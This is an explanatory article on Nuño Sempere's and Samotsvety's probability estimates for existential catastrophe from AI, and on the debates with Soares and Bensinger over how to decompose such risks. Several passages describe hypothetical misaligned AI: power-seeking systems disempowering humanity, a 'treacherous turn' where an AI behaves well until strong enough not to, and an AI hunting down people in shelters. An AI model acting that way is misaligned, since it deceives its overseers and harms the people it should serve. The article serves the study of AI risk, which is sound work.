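# Nuño Sempere's probability estimates and views on AI existential risk

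## The Samotsvety forecasts of 2022 and 2023 and what they measured

Nuño Sempere is a forecaster, a co-founder of the forecasting group Samotsvety and a founder of Sentinel, an organisation that watches for large-scale catastrophes. Since 2022 Sempere has given several estimates, alone and with others, of how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to end or permanently cripple human civilisation. In January 2023 Sempere put that chance at about 10%. Four months earlier Samotsvety had published group averages of 25% and 38% for related but different risks, and Sempere was one of the forecasters who contributed to them.

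An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. "Doom" is the informal word for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and Sempere gave his 10% probability of doom without defining the term or setting an end date. Misaligned takeover is a narrower term, meaning that AI systems with goals their makers did not intend take power from humanity. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning, and Samotsvety forecast its arrival twice, using a different definition each time.

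### Samotsvety and its track record

Samotsvety began with Misha Yagudin, Eli Lifland and Sempere forecasting as a team on Foretell, a public prediction platform later renamed INFER. They then invited people with strong forecasting records elsewhere, mostly on the site Good Judgment Open. A few members joined through social connections. Lifland wrote for Samotsvety that this tilted the group somewhat towards effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in EA regard AI as the gravest threat to the long-term future.

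Samotsvety's scores are very good. The team won Foretell's competition in 2020 and 2021, with a relative score of −3.259 in 2021 against −0.889 for the runner-up, according to Samotsvety's *Team achievements*. A relative score measures a team against other forecasters, and lower is better. Sempere came second among individuals in the 2021 season. His Brier score on Good Judgment Open is 0.206, against a median of 0.29. A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities a forecaster states and what then happens.

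It is unclear how far Samotsvety's track record carries over to AI. Samotsvety (2023) cautioned, when giving its own AI forecasts, that most of the questions behind that record concerned geopolitics or technology and had an answer within a year. Forecasters can learn from their errors on such questions soon afterwards, but they can't get that kind of feedback on a forecast for 2100.

### The September 2022 survey

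The survey grew out of a book review. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill had put the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at about 3%. Eli Lifland (2022) argued in *My take on What We Owe the Future* that this was too low, citing as one piece of evidence a series of Samotsvety meetings about *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith's report on how AI systems might disempower humanity. Lifland had expected a lot of scepticism at those meetings, but almost all the forecasters seemed to give at least a 5% chance of disempowerment by power-seeking AI by 2070, and many gave at least 10%. When a reader asked for the numbers, Lifland admitted that the group had not recorded them well and that some members had missed sessions, and sent out a new survey. The FTX Foundation, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, had separately asked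 the group for three forecasts, which brought the survey to five questions.

About five of the forecasters had some expertise in AI. Most of the group had read Carlsmith's report, those short of time had skimmed it or watched a talk, and they had discussed it section by section over a few weekly meetings. The survey used Carlsmith's term "APS system" for AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning (it makes plans and acts on them) and strategic awareness (its model of the world is good enough for it to overpower people). Lifland mentions no other shared text, so Carlsmith's way of dividing up the problem may well have shaped most of the answers.

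Eleven people replied. For each question, Lifland dropped the highest and lowest answers and combined the rest using the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 50%. Their odds are 1/9 and 1, the geometric mean of those odds is √(1/9 × 1) = 1/3, and odds of 1/3 correspond to a probability of 25%. An ordinary average would give 30%. The method gives confident forecasts more weight than an ordinary average does. If the first forecaster had said 1%, the combined figure would drop to about 9%, while the ordinary average would drop only to 25.5%.

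| Question | All 11 | The five not highly engaged in EA before joining | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| TAI by 2100, barring a catastrophe before TAI | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

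The 38% figure is the easiest to misread. It covers any existential catastrophe caused by AI, not just takeover, and is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. Someone who accepted it and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then would put the risk from AGI arriving by 2070 at 19%, before adding any risk from later arrival. The 25% is closer to an overall estimate of doom, but unlike Sempere's 10%, it is conditional on no earlier catastrophe, has an end date, and covers only takeover.

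Lifland calculated separate figures for the five forecasters who had not been highly engaged effective altruists before they joined, as a partial check on in-group bias. These five were slightly more confident than the whole group that TAI would come this century, and considerably less worried about it. Dividing the takeover figure by the TAI figure gives a rough chance of takeover if TAI arrives, which is about 31% for all eleven and about 16% for the five. So the five differed from the whole group mostly on what happens after powerful AI exists. The sample is small, and if Lifland trimmed the five in the same way as the eleven, each of their figures is based on only three people's forecasts. Several of the five had also become more involved with effective altruism since joining.

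The forecasters' estimates of the probability of takeover ranged from 3% to 91.5%, after they had read the same report and discussed it for weeks. Trimming had little effect on the 25% average. If Lifland removed the answers at the two ends of that range, restoring them would raise the result to about 27%. In the comments on *Samotsvety’s AI risk forecasts*, Lifland considered such spreads common on questions this hard and would have suspected herding if the answers had been closer together. On a few questions, one or two outliers at each end accounted for much of the range.

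Another commenter there pointed to an estimate of 2 to 2.5% on Metaculus, a site where anyone can register and forecast, and asked how two groups of forecasters could differ tenfold. Lifland answered that Metaculus rewards shallow forecasts on many questions, and that probably fewer than a fifth of its AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith. This is a reasonable criticism of Metaculus, but people who did put the time in also disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute brought worried experts together with a sceptical group made up mainly of superforecasters (forecasters with exceptional records). *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the experts gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12%, and that neither group changed its view much after working together. Some Samotsvety members are superforecasters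 too, so people with good records on short-range questions can evidently hold very different views about AI. Lifland asked readers not to overestimate the precision of the Samotsvety survey's numbers.

### The January 2023 update

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, was preparing a review of forecasts and asked Samotsvety for new ones. Members met on 21 January 2023. This time they forecast only when AGI would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines* (Yagudin, Mann and Sempere, 2023) reports eight anonymous forecasts, which average to a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100.

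Each forecaster also named the year by which AGI would be 50% likely, and the mean of those years was 2041. Six of the eight chose a year between 2034 and 2039, while the other two chose 2050 and 2060, which raised the mean. The eight agreed far more closely than the eleven had in September. Their answers for 2030 ranged only from 20% to 40%, so the geometric mean of odds gives nearly the same results as the ordinary average (30%, 63% and 82%). Two forecasters gave no year for a 90% chance because they thought it 10 to 20% likely that some other catastrophe would come first and AGI would never arrive.

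Yagudin and colleagues described the September figures for AGI, 32% within 20 years and 73% by 2100, as "a bit lower" than the new ones, and gave reasons for the rise. The forecasters had had more time to think, including about whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments. They had used the latest AI systems a lot and watched others build on them, and Microsoft was in talks to invest billions more in OpenAI.

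The forecasters had also changed how they reasoned. Some members still gave substantial weight to Laplace's law, a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened: after n failures and no success, the next attempt has a 1/(n + 2) chance of succeeding. If every year from 1956, when AI research began, to 2022 counts as a failed attempt, the chance for 2023 is 1/69, or about 1.4%. Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", a more elaborate method of the same kind, gives only a 20% chance of AGI or TAI by 2100, according to Epoch AI's summary. The group as a whole had moved away from such methods and towards picturing AI progress year by year, with explicit guesses about a slowdown or a war over Taiwan. The forecasters thought AGI by 2030 would be roughly 20% more likely without trouble over Taiwan. Epoch AI considered the change of method a large factor in the group's shorter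 timelines.

That change to year-by-year reasoning lets forecasters use what is known about current systems, which a method based only on the count of past failures leaves out. But it also makes the forecast depend on their own picture of how AI develops, where a record built on 12-month questions helps least. A reader asked whether the group was making short-term AI forecasts by which others could judge it. Yagudin had written down some "soft expectations" about the next generation of language models and encouraged other members to do the same, but he did not intend to share them on the forum.

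For Epoch's review, David Atkinson fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each of the eight forecasters' answers and combined the curves by the geometric mean of odds. This gave a 28% chance of AGI by 2030, about 60% by 2050 and 89% by 2100, with the 50% point in 2043. The largest difference was in the year for a 90% chance, which fell from 2164 to 2104. An ordinary gamma curve eventually climbs to 100%, so it can't represent the view that AGI may never come, which probably explains part of the gap.

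Epoch's staff weighted the five judgment-based forecasts they reviewed by how well calibrated they guessed each source to be, and gave Samotsvety's the highest weight, 0.40. Metaculus, with a median of 2039, came next at 0.23. A survey of 738 machine learning researchers, with a median of 2059, got 0.08. Opinion has since moved towards the earlier dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, current discussion runs from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

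Sempere took part in both exercises, but neither contains a forecast under Sempere's name. The eleven forecasters in September were Lifland and the ten people Lifland thanked, including Sempere. Trimming removed two answers from every question, so a given average may not include Sempere's answer. The forecasters were short of time, so the survey did not include their reasons. Lifland referred readers to the book review instead, but its reasoning and the 35% estimate for takeover that it supports are Lifland's alone. The January update lists ten people who joined the discussion or submitted forecasts, and it contains eight anonymous rows. There is no usable record of the earlier meetings on Carlsmith's report. These sources therefore do not provide a personal estimate by Sempere for 2021 or 2022.

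### Two definitions of AGI

In September the forecasters used the FTX Foundation's definition, under which AGI would have arrived once AI was transforming the world as profoundly as one would expect where "cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor". In January they instead defined AGI as the first system able to pass an adversarial Turing test against a "top-5% human", meaning someone who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of the population and who can also consult experts. In an adversarial test, the judges make a serious effort to identify the machine, and the human participants make a serious effort to prove that they are human. The machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a third of the human participants.

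After forecasting on a question that used this definition, Sempere set out doubts about it in *There will always be a Voigt-Kampff test*, a post named after the procedure in the film *Blade Runner* for telling androids from humans. An AI system may keep some peculiarity that gives it away for a very long time. Image generators may leave watermarks or draw bad hands and teeth. A language model may repeat certain phrases, misinterpret some jokes or lack information about last week's news. One such sign is enough for a hostile judge to identify the AI, but a customer may not care about any of them. Sempere had used the image generator DALL-E 2 to add a white shirt to a portrait, liked the result and put it on social media profiles, though the program had well-known flaws that a careful observer could use to detect it. By the same logic, AI could replace a great deal of human work long before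 it could survive determined questioning. A forecast of when AI will pass the test would then give a much later date than the one that matters to Sempere, who cared about something "closer to the real-world impact of these machines".

A commenter on the January update, aogara, accepted Sempere's point and added that an AI might pass the test and still change little, because regulation held it back or it cost more than the workers it would replace. The commenter also thought such an AI might pose no existential risk, if it had no goals of its own or lacked the means to overpower anyone, and would have preferred forecasts of economic growth, world energy use, or existential risk itself.

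Yagudin replied that the forecasters knew the definition was imperfect and had instructions to read it "in spirit", so that odd edge cases would not determine their answers. Sempere objected to one proposed replacement, gross domestic product, because it misses much of the value people create. Wikipedia, for example, adds far less to GDP than it is worth. The commenter was only partly satisfied, and thought people treat AGI too much as a single thing when different paths to it carry different risks.

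Reading the definition in spirit protects the forecast from a stray watermark, but each of the eight forecasters had to decide what the spirit was, and readers cannot tell from the published numbers whether they agreed. The new definition also makes it hard to tell how far the group's views had moved since September. For 2100 the rise was modest, from 73% to 81%. In the nearer term it looks large: the group had given AGI about a one in three chance by late 2042, and four months later its average date for an even chance was 2041. A literal reading of the new test should have pushed the dates later if Sempere was right about lingering peculiarities, and earlier if passing the test comes well before any economic effect. Some of the near-term jump is a change of mind, for the reasons the group gave, and some may come from the change of definition.

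## Sempere's 10% estimate and the case against long chains of reasoning

Two days after Samotsvety's meeting of 21 January 2023, Sempere published *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023). Sempere's personal estimates were about a 40% chance that APS systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, and about a 10% chance of doom. Most of the post explains why Sempere felt uneasy about much higher figures, such as 80% by 2070, though Sempere still thought the risk important. The post was largely a reaction to views Sempere had absorbed between 2016 and 2019 from people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about AI. Sempere allowed that perhaps nobody held those views any more.

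### What the two numbers imply

The 40% answers a question that closely follows the first premise of Carlsmith's argument, but Sempere mistakenly wrote out APS as "advanced-power-seeking". In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used the letters for advanced capabilities, planning and strategic awareness, and left whether such systems would seek power to a later step. Sempere probably meant Carlsmith's term. If the 40% were for systems that already seek power, it would be a far more pessimistic estimate.

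Together the two figures imply that Sempere thought the chance of doom from APS systems, if they arrive by 2070, was at most 25%, because a 40% chance of arrival multiplied by 25% gives the full 10%. The chance is lower if some of the 10% comes from systems that arrive after 2070 or from other kinds of AI. If a fifth of it does, the chance is 20%. Samotsvety's average for a similar question, the chance of existential catastrophe given AGI by 2070, was 38%, though the five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism averaged 23%.

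The 40% is puzzling because it is lower than all eight individual forecasts in the group's January update, the lowest of which was 44% for AGI by 2050, twenty years earlier. Sempere may not have submitted one of the eight. If Sempere did, the definitions could explain some of the difference. AGI in that update meant a system that passes a hostile Turing test, and such a system might be too expensive for general use, or might imitate a person in conversation without carrying out plans of its own. If nobody builds an APS system before AGI, a forecaster at 44% could reach 40% by thinking that affordable APS systems fail to follow by 2070 in about one in eleven cases where AGI arrives by 2050, which is easy to believe. A forecaster at the group's average of 63% would have to think this happens in more than a third of cases.

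But the definitions could also have the opposite effect. If Sempere's argument about telltale quirks is right, AI could become powerful long before it passes the test, and the figure for APS systems should then be the higher of the two. So the definitions easily explain the 40% only if Sempere was near the bottom of the group's range on AGI. Sempere may also have discounted the group's forecasts. The post describes AGI soon as not "particularly likely" and argues that unforeseen events, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, mostly delay it.

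### Carlsmith's six premises and Soares's objection

Sempere suspected that doom is more conjunctive than its proponents believe. An outcome is conjunctive if it needs several things all to happen, and disjunctive if any of several things could bring it about. Carlsmith's argument is conjunctive because all six of its premises must hold, and the probability of each assumes that the earlier ones are true.

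| Premise, for the period to 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek unintended power are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, and cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars | 65% | 14% |
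| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is the estimate of about 5% that Carlsmith published in April 2021, which he had raised to more than 10% by May 2022. Sempere's 10% is not low compared with the estimates from Carlsmith, whose method the post defends. Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply a risk of about 8% once APS systems are possible, a third of Sempere's upper limit. Sempere was disagreeing with people who put the risk at 70% or more.

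Nate Soares of MIRI was one of them. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares put the risk at 77% and warned of a "multi-stage fallacy", in which splitting an event into many steps can make the final estimate too low even if no single step is far off. People are reluctant to give any step 95%, and they struggle to fully imagine that all the earlier steps have already gone badly. Six steps at 90% multiply to 53%, six at 80% to 26%, and six at 70% to 12%, so slightly low estimates at each step greatly reduce the result. The chain also leaves out catastrophes that skip a step, such as a takeover in a world where the incentives to build APS systems were weak.

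Soares thought that even 77% was a bit too low, partly because of this fallacy. But Soares also took the gap between 5% and 77% as a sign of real disagreement about AI, and that seems right. The 77% was an estimate that three conditions would all hold, so someone who thinks each step is likely can multiply the steps and still get a high probability.

Soares also made the case in reverse, arguing that survival is the conjunctive outcome because many things must all go right. Posting as So8res (2022), Soares listed these conditions in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* and put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. A leading organisation must know of a way to use AGI that prevents disaster and have enough time to carry it out. Researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it. Managers must be able to tell a real solution from a fake one under enormous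 pressure, and the technology must not leak.

Soares acknowledged that this argument is open to the same error. In a made-up example, multiplying six requirements for doom at 80% each gives a 26% chance of doom, while multiplying six requirements for survival at 80% each gives a 74% chance of doom. Soares conceded that the requirements for survival are correlated, which makes survival more likely than the product of their probabilities, because a world competent enough to meet one would probably meet others. But he rated that competence very low, citing the US government's ban on private COVID tests early in the pandemic.

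Sempere replied in the forum comments that Soares had mostly stated what must go right without arguing for it, which is a fair criticism of what Soares called a toy model. Sempere also doubted the COVID comparison, since the Department of Defense would probably deal with a threat from AGI and seemed to Sempere much more competent. Under Soares's own post, a commenter called titotal pointed out that Soares had assumed an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, without listing this as a step. Rob Bensinger replied that human intelligence is so poor, compared with what is possible, that an early AGI would be capable enough to win. That is an argument for the missing step, but titotal's objection still counts against a figure above 90%, because being far better at science does not guarantee being able to defeat eight billion people.

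Sempere had felt social pressure to treat Soares's objection as a refutation of Carlsmith's method. Sempere argued that when a decomposition gives a low number, either the method is biased or the outcome really does require several things to happen, and that the principled response is to assign some probability to each explanation. For instance, an AI-caused catastrophe and human extinction resulting from it look like two steps that need separate estimates. Sempere leaned towards the second explanation but did not say how much probability to give each.

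Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, wrote the longest critical reply to Sempere's post but agreed with much of this. Bensinger found Soares's arguments good but thought "debunked" was too strong a word, and considered it a mistake to assume in advance that any risk is conjunctive or disjunctive instead of looking at the problem itself.

### Concepts from before deep learning

MIRI and others began their work in the 2000s, before deep learning (the training of large neural networks on data) took over the field. Sempere thought that many of the early arguments pictured AI as something like either AIXI or a vastly stronger version of Eurisko. AIXI is a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations, favouring simple ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Eurisko was a program of the 1970s and 1980s that revised its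 own rules of thumb. Sempere thought these pictures were useful for coming up with things that could go wrong, but didn't show that those things would happen.

Several familiar worries might therefore not apply by default to near-term AI, including alien values, a limitless desire for world domination, self-improvement, and the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so. Sempere was unsure which of these worries carry over to deep learning, and lowered the probability of doom for that reason.

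Bensinger drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that deep learning's success made doom more likely, because the method is opaque and indirect and gives developers few ways to control what goes on inside the system. Sempere asked what Bensinger was comparing deep learning with. In his view, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, does the kinds of things that its training reinforced, and an equally capable program with a hand-written goal and a drive for self-preservation would be much more frightening. Bensinger answered that GPT-3 is not an AGI, and that the fair comparison is between an AGI built by deep learning and one built the older way.

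Bensinger is right about the comparison, but it only partly answers Sempere's question. MIRI had expected people to reach AGI by learning more about how intelligence works, and expected this knowledge to help them make it safe. Deep learning is bad news compared with that expectation, but it could still be good news compared with a self-improving program that has a badly written goal. Sempere's objection is also weaker against Carlsmith than against the older arguments, because Carlsmith tried not to rely on utility maximisation or rapid self-improvement, and wrote with machine learning in mind.

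Sempere used the land value tax as an example of how a sound-looking argument can fail. Its supporters argue that it causes no waste, since nobody can respond to it by producing less land. But somebody has to measure what the bare land is worth, and that measurement can reintroduce waste. Sempere expected such problems to be worse in forecasts ten or thirty years ahead, where the concepts "shift like sand under your feet". This is a good reason to distrust a confident forecast but a weaker reason to make a low one, because flawed concepts can lead forecasters to miss a danger as easily as to imagine one.

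### Unlimited intelligence and near-term systems

A common argument for concern about AI is that an arbitrarily intelligent process would be a great danger to humanity, so the danger must begin at some level of intelligence. If AI keeps improving, it will reach the level of a human mind and then go far beyond it, so it will eventually be dangerous. Sempere agreed with this argument "in the limit", but thought it poor support for specific dangers in the near future. The same dangers may appear earlier in a limited and less harmful form, and even if a model correctly predicts when AI will surpass people, we can't conclude that the dangers of unlimited intelligence will arrive on the same date.

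According to Bensinger, people who take comfort from weak current systems usually mistake a reason for longer timelines for a reason to think AGI will never come. Bensinger thought people had made this mistake in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010. Milder early systems would reduce the risk only if there were a realistic path from them to preventing the dangerous ones. Extra years help if researchers use them to work out how to give AI the right goals, but otherwise they only postpone the outcome. Another commenter suggested such a path, a global moratorium before anyone builds superintelligence. Bensinger answered that people who share MIRI's views would welcome a delay of decades but don't think the world could agree on one.

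The length of the interval matters a great deal. Tom Davidson had just published a model of how fast AI might go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them, and van der Merwe and Stafforini reported in *#7* of their newsletter Future Matters that his median was about three years. That would leave little time to learn from early accidents. Sempere's point is also more relevant to a forecast with a deadline than to the 10%, which has none. If sufficiently advanced AI would be dangerous and is eventually built, a delay lowers the total chance of doom only if people use the time to reduce the danger.

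### "AGI, so what?"

For any definition of AGI precise enough to forecast, Sempere also saw some chance that AI would meet it without changing the world very much, even if the result would have looked like magic to earlier generations. People adapted to electricity, the internet and social media, and they might adapt to advanced AI. Sempere argued that even if AGI could transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did, it wouldn't necessarily transform it as much as anything possibly could.

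Bensinger accepted the logic but saw no reason to expect the resemblance. A steam engine does one kind of thing, whereas an AI that can reason about one science can probably reason about all of them, and discoveries in one help with the others. Bensinger would have been very surprised to see AI match human physicists or heart surgeons and stop improving. AI went from its first win against a professional at Go to being unbeatable in about a year. Software can also use more computing power as it becomes available, which a brain can't. Go has fixed rules and an immediate result, so it is weak evidence of how fast AI would improve at laboratory science, but Bensinger had several other reasons for expecting AI to pass human level quickly.

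Eli Dourado's *Heretical thoughts on AI*, which van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised in the same issue, gave Sempere some support. Dourado argued that regulation, lawsuits and public opposition hold back housing, energy, transport and health, and that even very capable AI may not change this. This is a serious argument about economic growth, but it is less reassuring about takeover, because a system that sought power against its makers' wishes would not need official approval. Sempere's claim that AGI might be unimpressive reduces the chance of doom only if the AI's abilities turn out to be modest, rather than our use of them.

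### From a model's output to an overall probability

Sempere distinguished the probability that a model gives from the all-things-considered probability, which allows for the chance that the model is wrong. Let m be the model's output, r the probability that the model is roughly right, and q the probability of doom if it isn't. Then:

P(doom) = r × m + (1 − r) × q

In an invented example, a forecaster's model gives an 80% probability of doom. The forecaster thinks the model is 50% likely to be roughly right, and would put doom at 5% if it is wrong. The overall probability is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 5% = 42.5%. To reach Sempere's 10% with the same 5% fallback, the forecaster would have to think the model only about 7% likely to be right. Moderate doubt about a model can therefore lower an estimate well below 80%, but getting from there to 10% requires rejecting the model almost entirely. Allowing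 for error can also raise an estimate. If the model gives 5%, is again 50% likely to be right, and the probability of doom if it is wrong is 15%, the overall probability is 10%.

Sempere had the weak impression that some of the most alarmed people skip this step. But Soares did allow for the chance that the whole model was "way off-base", and his estimate was still above 90%. The disagreement is therefore over r and q, and Sempere gave no value for either.

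Sempere did propose that Samotsvety estimate them. One suggested decomposition combines a model's probability with the probability that its concepts are robust enough to support a chain of inferences, and the risk if they aren't. A fuller version adds the probability that the model's hidden assumptions will hold. Among the simpler suggestions, one covers whether AGI will be a big deal, whether it will cause problems, and whether those problems will be existential. Another goes from advancing capabilities to social problems, then a great catastrophe, then human extinction. These simpler chains have fewer steps than Carlsmith's argument, or vaguer ones, but they are still conjunctive, so Soares's objection applies to them too. The first decomposition partly avoids the objection because it adds back the risk from cases the model leaves out. Some of the chains end in extinction, which is narrower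 than existential catastrophe, so forecasters who used them would get lower numbers for that reason alone.

Because of these doubts, Sempere called probabilities of 70% or 80% for AI catastrophe within our lifetimes "probably just incorrect". Bensinger objected that this implies almost nobody could have enough evidence for such probabilities, not just that Sempere lacks it. This is a good objection, because weak concepts and uncertain models justify Sempere in not holding such a view, but they don't show that everyone who holds it is mistaken. To show that, Sempere would need to know what evidence they have.

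### What Sempere drew from the 10%

Sempere didn't think the gap between 10% and the higher estimates mattered much in practice, because a 10% chance of losing the future is ample reason to work on AI safety. The gap matters more to someone deciding how much else to give up for that work. With a lower estimate, Sempere was slightly more concerned than the pessimists about risks other than AI, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and preferred the aim of getting humanity safely through the 21st century to a focus on AGI alone. Because forecasts across decades may not be accurate, Sempere was also more sympathetic to ways of making long-term decisions that don't depend on them.

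Sempere gives bunkers as an example of a measure that looks better on this view, since they could protect people against many kinds of disaster, including unforeseen ones. They would probably help less against the danger that Carlsmith described. Carlsmith observed that radioactive contamination is hard to contain but isn't trying to spread, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to stop it. A shelter that protects people from fallout or a pandemic might therefore fail against an AI system that is looking for it.

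## Selection effects and deference to AI safety researchers

Sempere's other main reason for distrusting high estimates is that a small, intelligent community has spent years building the case that AGI would be dangerous, while he knew of no community that had worked as hard on the case against. A newcomer who compares the two cases may find the one for doom stronger simply because more work has gone into it.

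### Who stays to argue

Many people who hear the case for AI risk find it absurd and move on, since few would spend a career refuting an idea they consider silly. Those who find it plausible are more likely to stay, and they spend years improving the arguments and answering common objections. The sceptics who left never develop their own case or reply to those answers. The visible arguments therefore favour doom, and would do so even if the view were false.

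Much of this account comes from members of Samotsvety whom Sempere quoted without naming. One of them compared AI safety advocates to Christian apologists, who greatly outnumber the people working full-time to refute them. A fair-minded reader of that literature will often think the Christians are winning the argument. Another example was Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God, written to reassure doubting Dominican priests. The proofs take some time to understand and longer to find flaws in.

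The forecasters were most worried about careful people who leave the field. A neuroscientist may doubt that larger networks will produce the relevant abilities, and a machine learning engineer may think progress in machine learning is slow. If asked for their reasons on the spot, they would probably give weak ones that advocates could answer well, but after years of work their case might be much more competitive. The sceptics who stay tend to be mild ones. The discussion mentioned Ben Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, two researchers at the sceptical end of the field who still think AI is a very big deal. A commenter on Sempere's post recommended Quintin Pope, whose estimate of doom was about 5%, as a well-informed optimist.

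Other Samotsvety members offered counterarguments, which Sempere mentioned but did not reproduce. His own impression was that the selection argument "packs a whole lot of punch".

Sempere had also heard enthusiasts say that every newcomer rejects their theory for different reasons, so they can convince anyone, but only one person at a time. Suppose ten newcomers each have five objections that none of the others share, and an advocate has thirty arguments. In each conversation the advocate has thirty arguments against five objections, although the newcomers have fifty objections in total. Sempere wanted to weigh all the arguments and objections together. This helps the sceptics only if their objections keep some force after the advocate has replied.

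### How much the evidence weakens

A likelihood ratio shows how strongly an observation supports a theory. It is the probability of the observation if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the theory is false. Multiplying the theory's odds before the observation by this ratio gives its odds afterward.

In an invented example, a reader gives a theory of AI doom a 20% chance, which is odds of 1/4, then studies the literature for a month and finds the arguments convincing. If both sides had done equal work, the reader might be convinced 80% of the time were the theory true and 20% were it false. The ratio of these probabilities is 4, which raises the odds to 1 and the theory's probability to 50%. If advocates had done most of the work, the reader might be convinced 90% of the time were the theory true and 60% were it false. The ratio would then be only 1.5, and the theory's probability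 would rise to about 27%.

In this example, selection removes most of the reader's reason to raise the probability, but it doesn't push the probability below 20%. Even if the arguments would convince the reader equally often either way, the ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay where it started. So the selection argument can cancel a reason to believe in doom, but it isn't evidence against doom. One of Sempere's colleagues made the same point by noting that defenders of evolution were right, though they also compiled large collections of rebuttals to creationists.

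Nobody has measured the relevant percentages, which depend on how easily a reader can check the argument. In the comments on the post, Sempere said that experiments, mathematical proofs and very compelling arguments would still change his mind, but that vague arguments would do so much less. Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism also had a community of believers, but that community's habits are irrelevant because experiments support the theory. Arguments about AI systems that do not exist yet are hard to check, so selection effects weaken them more.

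Sempere also asked for opinions outside effective altruism, posting the short *Skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* on the discussion site The Motte and inviting readers to explain "that I'm the crazy one". In a reply there that appears to be Sempere's, the conclusion drawn from the whole argument is only that the specifics of how the risk would develop are still open.

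### Have people searched both sides?

Bensinger thought selection was a minor factor. He wrote that by 2023 people had been arguing about AI risk for decades and had put a lot of effort into both sides. Even if they had put ten times as much work into finding reasons to worry, the imbalance would matter far less after a thousand arguments had been found than after ten, because few important ones would be left to find.

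This reply would be strong if both searches had been equally thorough, but Bensinger himself thought the sceptical one had been shallower. He described the arguments it produced as the kind people use to win a casual conversation or fill a popular science editorial. The Samotsvety members were worried about this same lack of depth. Almost three years later, *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) still found criticism of the idea particularly in popular media, and analysed that criticism philosophically. One of the paper's seven authors lists an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The field's age is also less reassuring if, as Sempere thought, many of its arguments were about kinds of AI that nobody ended up building.

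Sempere pointed out that Bensinger's job at MIRI was in research communications, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to argue the other side. Bensinger answered with a list of reasons for optimism that he had published. When another commenter objected that this was one post against a large body of warnings, Bensinger replied that people who sincerely believe a risk is high will naturally write more about it, and that if readers discount them for that, they have no way to be believed. He added that MIRI began as an attempt to build AGI as fast as possible and changed its mind, and that Peter Thiel, an early donor, stopped giving once he found the organisation too gloomy.

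This history is good evidence that MIRI did not become pessimistic for money, but Sempere's argument doesn't depend on that motive. He said he needed no conspiracy to explain AI arguments, just as he needed none to explain the many medieval proofs of God. Even if every advocate is honest, the collection of arguments can be lopsided because of who joined and who left. Some evidence about sceptics who stay comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration, where they barely changed their minds. So the arguments don't convince everyone who studies them, and agreement among people who chose to work on AI safety is weaker evidence than it seems.

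### Moving to the Bay Area

People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives, often come to think AI is more dangerous. Sempere took this as a sign of social pressure. Leaders there may treat short timelines and high risk estimates as the rational position, which gives newcomers a strong incentive to be persuaded. Being cut off from their normal surroundings also makes people more likely to accept unusual beliefs, including false ones. If moving would raise someone's estimate whether or not AI is dangerous, the increase is weak evidence about the risk.

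Sempere offered no figures for this effect, and there are other explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to move there, and those who arrive can talk to researchers who know current systems well. Bensinger found the idea of AI killing everyone hard to take seriously because it sounds like science fiction, and said that time and knowledgeable friends had helped him weigh it properly. He accepted that Sempere's experience might have differed.

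Bensinger also argued that people outside the community face stronger pressure in the opposite direction, toward low estimates. In his view, machine learning researchers have a financial and reputational stake in their technology being safe, and even a 10% estimate of doom could make them sound crazy. Academics do best to ignore the subject because papers on it are hard to publish in top journals. He thought a medium-sized estimate was the most comfortable to hold within effective altruism.

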